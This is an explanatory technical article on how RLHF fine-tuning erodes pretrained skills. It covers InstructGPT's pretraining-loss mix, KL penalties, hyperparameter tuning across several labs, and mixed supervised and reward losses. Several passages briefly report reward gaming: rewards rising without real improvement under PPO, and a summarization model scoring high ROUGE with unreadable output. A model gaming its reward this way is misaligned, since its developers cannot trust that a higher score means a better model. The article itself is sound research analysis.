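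That doesn't explain why the pretraining term didn't remove this habit. A plausible reason is that an instruction followed by a passage looks more like a customer's request than a web page, so the reward influences the model's answer more than the pretraining text does. The prompt layouts offer some support for this. Even in the zero-shot version, a SQuADv2 prompt can contain earlier questions about the same paragraph with their answers, whereas the DROP prompt gives a passage and a single question. The earlier answers show the model how short an answer should be, and the 175B model may have inferred the required form from them when the smaller models could not.

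Plain PPO's drop on translation looks more like a real loss of skill. Fifteen solved examples leave little doubt about what the task is, but they raised the 175B PPO model's BLEU score only from 24.16 to 26.58, still 13 points short of GPT-3. However, a good translation can also get a low BLEU score if its wording differs from the reference.

The paper's table of scores doesn't show how much of the decline came before reinforcement learning, because it leaves out the checkpoint PPO started from, which was trained more lightly than the SFT baseline in the table. On zero-shot DROP, the 175B baseline is 11.7 points below GPT-3 and PPO is 14.5 points below, but this doesn't establish that PPO inherited most of its decline. The baseline is a poor substitute for the missing checkpoint, because on zero-shot SQuADv2 the 1.3B PPO model scores 8.5 points higher than the baseline, which would be strange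 if PPO had started there and only lowered scores.

### Training for longer

An experiment on training length gives some evidence about the missing starting point. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model with PPO-ptx for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number, using three random seeds. At the start of this training, the model scored higher than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2. So at this size, the supervised stage, with its 10% of pretraining data, had apparently not lowered scores on either test, at least with the kind of prompt used.

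As training went on, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP slipped slightly below GPT-3's, even though the pretraining term was active throughout. A small gap had already appeared in the main few-shot results after the usual 256,000 episodes, when the 1.3B PPO-ptx model scored 58.33 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 58.86, and 23.89 on DROP against 25.43. The pretraining term slowed the decline but did not stop it, perhaps because it protects rare skills only weakly.

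The researchers found no benefit from the longer run, which trained the 1.3B model beyond 256,000 episodes. Part of the protection in the published models may therefore come from stopping early. A developer who needed a much longer run could not rely on the same coefficient to maintain these scores.

### What human raters preferred

Adding the pretraining term made no large difference to how often labelers preferred a model's answers to those of the 175B SFT baseline. For this main comparison, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The benchmark results would matter less if the term had made the models worse at what these customers wanted. Labelers preferred the 175B PPO-ptx model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They also preferred the 1.3B PPO-ptx model to the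 175B GPT-3. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

The researchers did find that, on another set of prompts, the larger PPO-ptx models performed slightly worse than the versions without the pretraining term. Customers had written these prompts for GPT-3, so many were text set up for a good continuation to complete the task, rather than instructions. The result is somewhat surprising because the pretraining term trains models to continue text, and the paper doesn't explain why it happened.

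In these ratings, labelers had no strong objection to the plain PPO models, even though the largest had lost a third of its translation score. Customers rarely asked for the skills that had declined, so the losses had little effect on the ratings. The pretraining term mainly helps people who use the model for tasks the training prompts don't cover.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the release, says the models deployed to customers learned from the same human feedback through a similar but slightly different method. The scores are therefore for the research models, and the announcement doesn't say how much the deployed ones differed.

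### Truthfulness

Pretraining text contains falsehoods as well as useful skills. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat such falsehoods, using 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the model's training text. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, as one would expect if models learn the falsehoods from their training text and larger models learn that text better.

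An answer counts as true if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" passes. For that reason the benchmark also counts the answers that are both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues used three prompts: six trivia questions with answers (the QA prompt), an instruction to be careful and to say "I have no comment" when unsure, and the two combined. These are the shares of true and informative answers:

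| Prompt | 1.3B PPO | 1.3B PPO-ptx | 6B PPO | 6B PPO-ptx | 175B PPO | 175B PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.524 | 0.285 | 0.574 | 0.464 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| Instruction | 0.559 | 0.339 | 0.187 | 0.350 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| QA and instruction | 0.789 | 0.242 | 0.704 | 0.399 | 0.588 | 0.315 |

GPT-3 scored between 0.186 and 0.267 throughout, so PPO produced a very large gain with the QA prompt. Adding the pretraining term removed about an eighth of that gain at 175B, more than a quarter at 6B, and nearly three quarters at 1.3B.

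With the instruction alone, the pretraining term raised the two larger models' scores for answers that were both true and informative, even though the share of true answers fell from 0.928 to 0.733 at 6B and from 0.879 to 0.815 at 175B. Plain PPO had made these models so cautious that many of their answers were true but uninformative, and with the pretraining term they gave definite answers more often. PPO-ptx produced a smaller share of true answers than PPO with every prompt at every size.

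The figures in this table come from an automatic judge, a GPT-3 model trained on human verdicts. In 2022, Evans, Lin and Hilton compared its verdicts with human ones on a random subset of answers and found that it overestimated InstructGPT's performance. InstructGPT often hedges, for instance by saying that a question is hard to settle because the answer depends on several factors. In the judge's training data, hedged answers tended to be true, but a hedge like this is false if the factors are unrelated to the difficulty. Long answers can also look informative just because they mention concrete facts. The absolute scores are therefore too high, and the gap between PPO and PPO-ptx may also be wrong if one hedges more than the other.

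Human ratings in the InstructGPT paper support a more modest version of the result. The models trained with reinforcement learning showed small but significant improvements in truthfulness over GPT-3, except the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Adding the pretraining term therefore appears to have cancelled the entire gain in truthfulness for the smallest model.

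No experiment in the paper isolates why next-token training on web text has this effect, so the explanation here is an interpretation. The next-token loss doesn't depend on whether a continuation is true. If pages about broken mirrors mostly go on to mention bad luck, the pretraining gradient raises the probability of "bad luck" after such a phrase, while the reward lowers it when a customer asks about mirrors. A model can satisfy both objectives if it can distinguish web pages from customers' questions, but the QA prompt makes this harder because a list of trivia questions with answers looks much like a web page. A small model may also have less capacity to separate the two contexts, which would explain why the 1.3B model gave back the most.

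Another possible explanation doesn't involve the content of the pretraining text. PPO-ptx may have moved less far toward the reward in the same number of episodes, and so kept more of GPT-3's old behavior of every kind. Replacing the pretraining text with text free of common misconceptions would distinguish the two explanations. If truthfulness still fell by as much, the falsehoods in the text could not be the main cause. Lin and colleagues argued in 2021 that using training objectives other than imitating web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making models larger. PPO-ptx adds that imitation back into the stage of training that had reduced its effects.

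### Bias and toxicity

The pretraining term also returned the models to GPT-3's behavior on tests of social bias, though here that was arguably an improvement. CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in a detail such as a name associated with a particular group. Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to the two sentences and computed the entropy in bits, which ranges from 0 when the model is certain of one sentence to 1 when it has no preference. A score of 0.41 corresponds to a probability split of about 92 to 8, and 0.33 to about 94 to 6.

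| CrowS-Pairs entropy | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, no instruction | 0.448 | 0.355 | 0.448 |
| 6B, no instruction | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.434 |
| 175B, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| 1.3B, instruction to be respectful | 0.419 | 0.281 | 0.310 |
| 6B, instruction to be respectful | 0.413 | 0.258 | 0.273 |
| 175B, instruction to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

PPO lowered the entropy, which here indicates more bias. When the prompt had no instruction, the pretraining term restored entropy almost exactly to GPT-3's level, and the same happened on a second bias test, Winogender. Entropy is a crude measure of bias, though, because it shows how strongly a model prefers one sentence but not whether that sentence is the stereotyped one. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that models trained on instructions are simply more certain in general.

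In the lower half of the table, where the prompt asks for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion, PPO-ptx stays far below GPT-3 and close to PPO. A bare sentence is the kind of text used in the pretraining term, while an instruction resembles the prompts on which the model was rewarded. The contrast between the halves is consistent with the model having learned to behave differently in the two contexts. It is easier to interpret than the TruthfulQA results because the same sentences appear in both halves.

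Toxicity followed a similar pattern, but the changes were smaller. When the 1.3B and 6B models continued a given opening without any instruction, PPO lowered the average toxicity score from about 0.229 to 0.214, while PPO-ptx scored about 0.228. The pretraining term thus undid a small reduction that OpenAI wanted. At 175B, PPO barely lowered the score, from 0.231 for GPT-3 to 0.228.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining mix may make undesirable behavior more likely where the pretraining data contains it. They propose filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it. Both proposals keep the replay, but the replayed text would no longer match what GPT-3 originally learned from. They also cite earlier work in which a model trained on filtered text produced less harmful output but became slightly worse at predicting language, which is the ability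 PPO-ptx is meant to preserve.

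## How the coefficient, the data ratio and the KL penalty were tuned

OpenAI's version of PPO-ptx uses a pretraining loss coefficient $\gamma$ of 27.8, a pretraining data ratio of 8 and a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues chose these values in separate sweeps, mostly on the 1.3B model, where each run takes little compute. They used benchmark scores to choose $\gamma$ and human ratings to choose $\beta$ and the learning rate, and they set the data ratio as a compromise between pretraining loss and training time. Separate sweeps can't show whether some other combination of the three would have done better.

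### The pretraining loss coefficient

With $\gamma$ at 20 or above, the 1.3B model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered, though some tasks were more sensitive to the coefficient than others. The validation reward fell as $\gamma$ rose. OpenAI chose 27.8, which also seemed to work for the 6B and 175B models.

It isn't clear why there should be a threshold. In the two-parameter toy model, any positive $\gamma$ repairs the damage if training lasts long enough, so 20 could be the point where recovery becomes fast enough to finish within 4,000 updates. OpenAI's longer run is evidence against this, because scores on SQuADv2 and DROP slipped during training at the usual $\gamma$, whereas a slow recovery would have raised them. More likely, the reward and the pretraining text kept pulling shared weights in different directions, and $\gamma$ determined where they balanced. A long run with a small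 $\gamma$ would test this more directly.

Labelers also rated the models' answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and these ratings hardly changed with $\gamma$, even though the reward did. The differences may have been too small to notice. If the average reward drops by 0.2, the reward model's scores imply that labelers will prefer the weaker model's answer about 45% of the time instead of 50%, and it takes nearly 400 comparisons to distinguish that gap from chance. The lost reward may also have had little to do with answer quality. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward could rise in plain PPO runs without a matching improvement as judged by humans or GPT-4. If a larger $\gamma$ mainly removes reward of this kind, it doesn't make the answers worse for users.

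### A stronger KL penalty in place of the mix

Unlike the pretraining mix, a stronger KL penalty needs no extra data. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether it could replace the mix by setting $\gamma$ to 0 on the 1.3B model and raising $\beta$ in steps to 2.0, 100 times its usual value. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, and the validation reward dropped sharply.

The test favored the penalty because the reference model in these runs was the pretrained GPT-3, not the SFT model, so the penalty pulled the model back toward the one whose scores it was meant to recover. This pull is very strong when $\beta$ is 2.0. By Lambert's formula, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of only 1.6 when $\beta$ is 2.0, compared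 with $e^{50}$ when $\beta$ is 0.02. A model at the optimum for 2.0 would answer customers almost as GPT-3 does, which is consistent with the sharp drop in reward.

The benchmark scores probably stayed low because the penalty, as in the toy model, applies only to the training prompts. Noise may also have contributed, since PPO estimates the penalty from sampled tokens, and raising $\beta$ a hundredfold also multiplies the random part of the estimate by 100.

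The researchers conclude from this result that the pretraining data distribution is critical for keeping the pretrained model's abilities. The experiment shows that a constraint on customers' prompts isn't enough, but not that the constraint on other text has to be a next-token loss. A KL penalty computed on pretraining text, which would compare the model's predictions with GPT-3's at every token, might have worked as well, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

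### The KL penalty alongside the mix

The KL penalty was still needed with the pretraining term in place. Human ratings were best at a $\beta$ of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The poor result at 0 makes sense, because training on pretraining text does little to stop a model from learning to give answers on customers' prompts that the reward model scores too highly.

Choosing $\beta$ by reward alone would have led to a poor setting. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a grid search with batches of 512 answers and two passes over each batch. Between 0.3 and 0.05, a smaller $\beta$ led to a higher final reward. Zheng and colleagues also found that a weaker penalty gave a higher reward, and those runs moved further from the original model. Extrapolated, this trend favors no penalty at all, one of the two settings that OpenAI's labelers rated poorly.

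The two papers also show how much the KL penalty's role depends on whether training is stable. Zheng and colleagues call the penalty critical because a weight of 0.05 let them train longer without the model's answers collapsing into a few fixed patterns. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, runs could collapse even with a penalty, and the value function's loss rose steeply before or during the collapse, a warning sign that the reward doesn't provide.

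Published values of $\beta$ lie fairly close together. The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese open model, used 0.01, and those of Qwen, another one, used 0.04. *Safe RLHF* lists 0.1, but its method halves the effect. The method trains on a reward $r$ and a cost $c$ weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$, and it applies half of the KL penalty to each. With $k$ for the log of the probability ratio between the trained model and the reference, the combined signal is

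$$\frac{\left(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k\right)-\lambda\left(c+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k\right)}{1+\lambda}=\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}\,k$$

so a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.05, apart from the effects of clipping. All of these values then fall between 0.01 and 0.05. The published values of $\gamma$ run from 0.5 to 27.8, a much wider range, though part of the spread may only reflect how each program scales rewards and averages token losses.

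### The data ratio and the cost in training time

The pretraining data ratio sets how many examples go into each estimate of the pretraining gradient. Ouyang and colleagues varied it while holding $\gamma$ constant. At a ratio of 4, the loss on pretraining text often rose during a run, which the pretraining term is meant to prevent. Preliminary experiments with a ratio of 32 gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. The team chose 8, which doubled the training time compared with PPO alone.

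If the added time is proportional to the amount of pretraining text, the doubling at 8 gives an estimate for the other two ratios:

| Pretraining data ratio | Pretraining examples per update | Examples in a full run | Training time (PPO alone = 1) | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1.0 million | about 1.5 | Pretraining loss often rose |
| 8 | 512 | 2.0 million | 2 | Chosen as a compromise |
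| 32 | 2,048 | 8.2 million | about 5 | Better human ratings in preliminary tests |

More data helps at a constant $\gamma$ because it reduces the noise in the gradient. At the start of a run the true average gradient is close to zero, so the gradient from a small sample is mostly chance variation. The update multiplies that variation by 27.8 and moves the weights in a partly random direction, which tends to make predictions worse. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a ratio of 8 has about 71% of the noise of a ratio of 4, and a ratio of 32 has about 35%. Raising $\gamma$ doesn't have the same benefit, because it amplifies the noise along with the useful part of the gradient.

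The better human ratings at a ratio of 32 are harder to explain. The pretraining term is meant to protect skills that customers seldom asked for, and the ratings hardly changed with $\gamma$. Less noise in the combined gradient may have helped PPO optimize the reward. OpenAI had only preliminary results at this ratio, so the improvement may also be due to chance.

The noise depends on the number of pretraining examples per update, which is the minibatch size multiplied by the ratio. OpenAI tried minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 episodes on the 1.3B model. A size of 32 did slightly better than 64, but OpenAI used 64 for the final models because it made better use of the hardware. A minibatch of 32 at a ratio of 8 comes with 256 pretraining examples, the same number as a minibatch of 64 at a ratio of 4. The researchers don't report whether the pretraining loss also rose with the minibatch of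 32 at that ratio. They also tried total batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 answers and found 512 best in human evaluations.

A smaller decision was which model to start PPO from. OpenAI compared starting models trained for one or two epochs on demonstrations mixed with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% mix stood out in human ratings, and the researchers reported that the final results didn't seem sensitive to the choice. Replay during the supervised stage adds little compute because that stage is short, but this comparison is only weak evidence that it helps.

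### Learning rates

Adding the pretraining term also made training more stable at high learning rates. For the 1.3B and 6B models, Ouyang and colleagues tried learning rates from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. Without the term, every run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale, diverged. With it, human ratings depended less on the learning rate. For the 175B model, the researchers had the resources to test only two rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶.

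One possible explanation is that Adam divides each step by the usual gradient size. Suppose the PPO gradient for some weight typically has size 1, and the pretraining gradient, after multiplication by $\gamma$, varies independently with a typical size of 2. The combined gradient then has a typical size of $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or about 2.2, so the PPO part moves the weight less than half as far as it would alone. The mix therefore lowers the effective learning rate for the reward, which would make higher nominal rates safe. It would also lower the reward reached in a fixed number of updates, as OpenAI observed when it raised $\gamma$.

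If this explanation is right, some of the benchmark recovery may come from slower learning on the reward rather than from the content of the pretraining text. Slower learning can't explain all of it, because the PPO-ptx models beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, and slower learning alone would at best have kept them level with GPT-3. A run that replaced the pretraining gradient with random noise of the same size would separate the two effects.

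*Safe RLHF* included a supervised loss in every update and used a learning rate of 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ in all three rounds, above the point at which OpenAI's plain PPO runs broke down. Its training was stable, but this is only loosely consistent with OpenAI's finding because it also used a narrower clipping range (0.1 instead of 0.2) and a different 7B model. The developers of Qwen and InternLM2 both chose 1 × 10⁻⁶, well below the lowest rate in OpenAI's sweep.

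### Later models trained with the term

Qwen's developers added a pretraining gradient in 2023 to reduce the alignment tax. With their particular reward model, they found that the KL penalty alone was enough to counter the tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but they did not extend this conclusion to code and mathematics. They considered it essential to use far more pretraining data than PPO data. Too large a coefficient considerably hindered learning from the reward model, while too small a coefficient reduced the tax only slightly. These are the most specific practical observations on $\gamma$ after InstructGPT, but the developers did not report the coefficient's value, the data ratio or scores from the comparisons.

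Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of the pretraining loss on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese that covers 52 subjects. They tested a 7B Chinese model with solved examples in the prompt. PPO lowered its score, and adding pretraining data to PPO made the drop smaller. They present the scores only as a bar chart and leave the value of $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$, their name for $\gamma$, to their published code. They list the pretraining loss as part of PPO-max, their recommended version of PPO, but the chart compares "PPO-max" with "PPO-ptx", so the PPO-max run in this comparison presumably left the loss out.

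Their results also suggest that the KL penalty misses damage outside the training prompts. With a penalty of 0.05, answers improved while the measured divergence from the SFT model stayed near zero. C-Eval scores fell after PPO. The two results may come from different runs, so they don't prove that a model can lose knowledge with almost no measured divergence, but they are what we would expect if the penalty measures only changes in answers to the training prompts.

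InternLM2's developers set $\gamma$ to 0.5 in 2024 and used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. They published scores for the model before and after reinforcement learning:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 20B before | 20B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 63.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 60.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 | 63.0 |
| AGIEval (admission and qualification exams) | 49.0 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
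| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 51.4 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.9 |
| FLORES (translation to and from English, BLEU) | 15.5 | 15.2 | 17.0 | 16.9 |

None of these scores fell by more than 1.8 points. In mathematics, the 7B model rose from 68.8 to 70.7 on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and fell from 11.3 to 9.5 on university-level ones (TheoremQA). By contrast, the largest GPT-3 model lost 13 BLEU points in translation after plain PPO in 2022. The scores are consistent with the pretraining term having protected InternLM2, but there is no run without the term for comparison. The losses could also have been small because the learning rate was low, or because the supervised stage had already taught the model most of the behavior that PPO rewarded.

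The next table puts the settings side by side, though the sizes of the coefficients don't rank the methods by strength.

| Model or work | Size | $\gamma$ | Pretraining data | $\beta$ | Reported effect | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.3B to 175B | 27.8 | 8 examples per episode | 0.02 | Recovered most few-shot losses, lowered validation reward | Full scores with and without the term, plots of the sweeps |
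| Zheng and colleagues (2023) | 7B | In their code | Amount not stated | 0.05 in the main KL test | Smaller drop on C-Eval | Bar chart |
| Qwen (2023) | 14B | Not stated | Far more than the PPO data | 0.04 | Penalty sufficient except for code and mathematics | No scores |
| *Safe RLHF* (2023) | 7B | 8, then 2, then 1 | Supervised examples instead | 0.1, in effect 0.05 | Effect of the term not measured separately | Settings only |
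| InternLM2 (2024) | 7B and 20B | 0.5 | About half the PPO volume | 0.01 | Preserved earlier knowledge | Scores before and after RL, none without the term |

Only InstructGPT's row rests on full scores from runs with and without the term.

### Where the reports conflict

The developers disagree most clearly about how much pretraining data to use. Qwen's developers call for far more pretraining data than PPO data, and OpenAI used eight pretraining examples per PPO episode, but InternLM2's developers used half as much pretraining data as PPO data. If InternLM2's developers counted examples, their ratio was one sixteenth of OpenAI's. If they counted tokens, the gap would be at least twice as large, because OpenAI's pretraining examples could be at least twice as long as its model's answers.

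The size of each update may explain the disagreement between Qwen and InternLM2 better than model size does, since the Qwen model has 14 billion parameters and the two InternLM2 models have 7 and 20 billion. OpenAI's minibatch of 64 episodes needed a ratio of 8 to include 512 pretraining examples. A minibatch of 1,024 episodes would include the same number, with about the same noise, at a ratio of 0.5. A developer who trains with large minibatches could therefore use far less pretraining data per episode and lose little.

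The kind of text may also matter. OpenAI drew its examples at random from GPT-3's training data, most of which had nothing to do with the skills at risk. InternLM2's developers kept training on long texts from books and code repositories through the reinforcement learning stage to preserve the model's ability to handle long inputs. Text selected for one skill protects that skill more per example than a random sample in which it is rare, but protects other skills less. The half-volume figure can't show whether that happened.

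The developers may also have judged success differently. OpenAI rejected a ratio of 4 because the loss on pretraining text often rose. A team that checks only benchmark scores after training could miss such a rise and keep the ratio.

The findings on the KL penalty also conflict. OpenAI could not repair reading comprehension even with a $\beta$ of 2.0, whereas Qwen's developers found that 0.04 was enough. Model size could explain much of the difference. OpenAI ran its test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of Qwen's. Anthropic's small models showed an alignment tax, but its two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did not, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that they avoided it without any pretraining gradients. Qwen's model falls in the size range where Anthropic saw no tax.

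In OpenAI's results, however, plain PPO hurt the 175B model more than the smaller ones on all five main tests, so size alone can't make the penalty sufficient. The baselines may also differ. OpenAI measured drops in performance from the pretrained model, so they include any harm from the supervised stage. Qwen's developers don't specify their baseline, but if it was their SFT model, the penalty only had to limit the further harm from PPO. Their learning rate was also lower than any in OpenAI's sweep.

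Reports also disagree about code. Qwen's developers judged the penalty favorably but didn't extend that judgment to code. According to the survey, however, Anthropic's models that had already been trained on Python got better at HumanEval, a set of programming problems, after RLHF. Those models had recently been trained thoroughly on code. A general chat model that learned to program mainly in pretraining may be more likely to lose coding ability when the reward comes from ordinary conversation.

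Developers also disagree about how much the penalty matters for stability. Zheng and colleagues found it critical, and contrast this with Anthropic's experience, where a weight of 0.001 made no significant difference. The survey suggests that this is because larger reward models were much harder to exploit in Anthropic's experiments. If so, a 7B model trained against a reward model of the same size would need a large penalty to keep it away from outputs that are scored wrongly, while a model trained against a stronger reward model would need a smaller one. People often leave out the reward model's size when they compare values of $\beta$.

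Both OpenAI and Qwen's developers saw reward fall when the coefficient was too large. Qwen's developers also saw damage to the final alignment, while OpenAI's labelers hardly noticed changes in $\gamma$, perhaps because OpenAI never set it high enough for people to see the difference. Qwen's developers gave no value or plot, so it is impossible to tell how far apart the two ranges were.

### Settings in open-source software

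Most developers start from a software package's settings instead of running sweeps like OpenAI's. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023) introduced a system built to replicate InstructGPT's training pipeline. A repost of the project's description, *Deepspeed Chat*, presents "mixture training" as a way to retain performance on pretraining benchmarks. It lists this as an optional feature alongside a running average of the weights, which OpenAI also used.

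Other packages include the term but turn it off by default. OpenDILab's *ppo trainer* has a coefficient for supervised loss on pretraining data that defaults to 0. It also keeps a running average of the weights, with a default decay rate of 0.992, the same as OpenAI's. The default settings therefore use only one of InstructGPT's two additions to PPO, the weight averaging. The initial KL coefficient is 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's.

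PaddleNLP's *RLHF* guide describes a program modeled on the code for *Safe RLHF*. The program uses the pretraining loss only if the user supplies a dataset for it, and the example configuration uses Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers. The guide lists the loss with reward normalization as a common way to stabilize PPO. This is closer to OpenAI's finding about learning rates than to the loss's original purpose of protecting benchmark scores.

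Elsewhere, the usual controls are clipping and KL penalties. Swift documents a default $\beta$ of 0.05 for PPO and settings for clipping and the value function. Its "gamma" option is the discount factor for future rewards, so setting it to 27.8 would produce a very different algorithm. In verl, the settings for the trained model's loss include a KL term that is off by default and has a coefficient of 0.001. OpenRLHF's *common options* list a coefficient for next-token loss among the settings for supervised fine-tuning, reward models and direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

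Researchers outside the large laboratories often can't get the original pretraining text, which is a more basic obstacle than choosing $\gamma$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) therefore computes the term on its supervised fine-tuning data, as *Safe RLHF* did two years earlier. It still adds the term to PPO to prevent forgetting, with $\gamma$ balancing the two losses. OpenAI's sweeps offer little guidance for this version, because supervised examples are answers to prompts and so are much closer than web pages to what the reward model scores. Both the term's conflict with the reward and the range of skills it protects may be quite different.

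## Supervised loss on selected answers instead of pretraining text

When the added log-likelihood term uses answers to prompts instead of web pages, it trains the model on the task as well as protecting its old skills. The answers may come from people, stronger models, a collection hand-picked by developers, or the model being trained.

With answers as its text, the term also acts on the same prompts as the reward. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the combined goal as

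$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\mu\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of the supervised term and $\pi_{\text{expert}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrated answers. PPO-ptx uses the same forward KL divergence, but on pretraining text, which a model can mostly tell apart from prompts. Here a single distribution over answers to each prompt has to serve both goals.

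Lv and colleagues conclude that the two terms have no intrinsic conflict. This is exactly true if the expert is always right and the reward measures only correctness, because the expert's distribution then earns the full reward with zero divergence. But a model at that optimum copies the expert in everything, including style. Suppose a problem has a short correct answer and a long one, and the expert writes the long one 90% of the time. Any split between the two earns the full reward, but with any positive $\mu$ the only optimum is the expert's 90–10 split, so the supervised term alone determines how often the model writes the long one.

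If the expert is sometimes wrong, the supervised loss conflicts with the reward. For example, if a fifth of the expert's answers are wrong and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimal model answers wrongly 1.8% of the time when the supervised weight $\mu$ is 0.1 and 10.6% when $\mu$ is 1.

Protection, meanwhile, extends only to skills that the chosen answers use. Solutions to mathematics problems in English do little to preserve a model's French.

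### Reference answers in translation and summarization

Researchers mixed the two losses for single tasks well before InstructGPT. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), a translation model first trains on pairs of sentences until it stops improving. A second stage then maximizes

$$J=J_{\text{RL}}+\mu\,J_{\text{ML}},\qquad \mu=0.017$$

where $J_{\text{ML}}$ is the log-likelihood of the reference translations and $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the expected reward of the model's own. The reward, called GLEU, compares the runs of one to four tokens in a translation with those in the reference. It takes the share of the reference's runs that the translation contains and the share of the translation's runs that the reference contains, and uses the smaller. The program subtracts the average reward of 15 sampled translations, much as PPO subtracts a prediction. Google's researchers added the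 likelihood term to stabilize training. Both terms depend on the same reference sentence, so they conflict less than a reward and a web page might.

The second stage raised the BLEU score for English to French from 38.95 to 39.92, but the score for English to German fell from 24.67 to 24.60. On 500 French translations, human raters gave an average of 4.46 out of 6 to a set of models before the second stage and 4.44 to a set after it. The researchers doubted that reinforcement learning improved real quality and left it out of their experiments on production data. They reported no run with $\mu=0$, so the results don't show what the likelihood term contributed. Two years later, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) still described the term's stabilizing effect as an assumption.

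Better evidence comes from summarization. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, minimized

$$L=w\,L_{\text{RL}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{ML}},\qquad w=0.9984$$

(They call this weight $\gamma$.) The reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. The program sampled one summary and generated another by always taking the likeliest token, then made the sampled one more probable if it scored higher and less probable if it scored lower. Human raters judged 100 of the resulting summaries of news articles on a scale from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary:

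| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest overlap and by far the worst prose. One of its summaries, of an article about a motor race, ended in stray words such as "In" and "And", yet it scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's readable version scored 44. Adding the likelihood term lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.3 points and raised readability by almost 3 points. The term kept the flawed reward from degrading the model's existing fluency. In RLHF, a KL penalty usually does this, but this objective had none.

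A weight of 0.0016 on the likelihood is small but may still matter, because the likelihood term raises the probability of every reference token on every pass through the data. Updates from sampled summaries are larger per token. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the one it competes with, each of its tokens has a weight of about 0.05, some 30 times that of a reference token. However, these updates raise or lower probabilities depending on the score, so they partly cancel.

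*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) attributes the very high weight on the reward to ROUGE's shortcomings, and reports that a more sensible metric produced a better model with a lower weight. This result doesn't show that ROUGE's shortcomings caused the high weight. Paulus and colleagues introduced the weight $w$ to offset the difference in size between the two losses, so a metric with a different spread of scores would need a different weight even if it were no better.

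### Expert solutions for reasoning models

Mixed losses returned in 2025 for a different reason. Developers were training models to reason, using rewards from a program that checks the final answer. They often used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO with no value function. GRPO samples several answers to one problem and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then usually dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

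An expert's solution provides a gradient even then. Developers usually train on such solutions before using reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) that this first stage could lower accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, on solutions by the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, then declined slightly as the model overfitted.

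Their method, CHORD, combines both losses in every update:

$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

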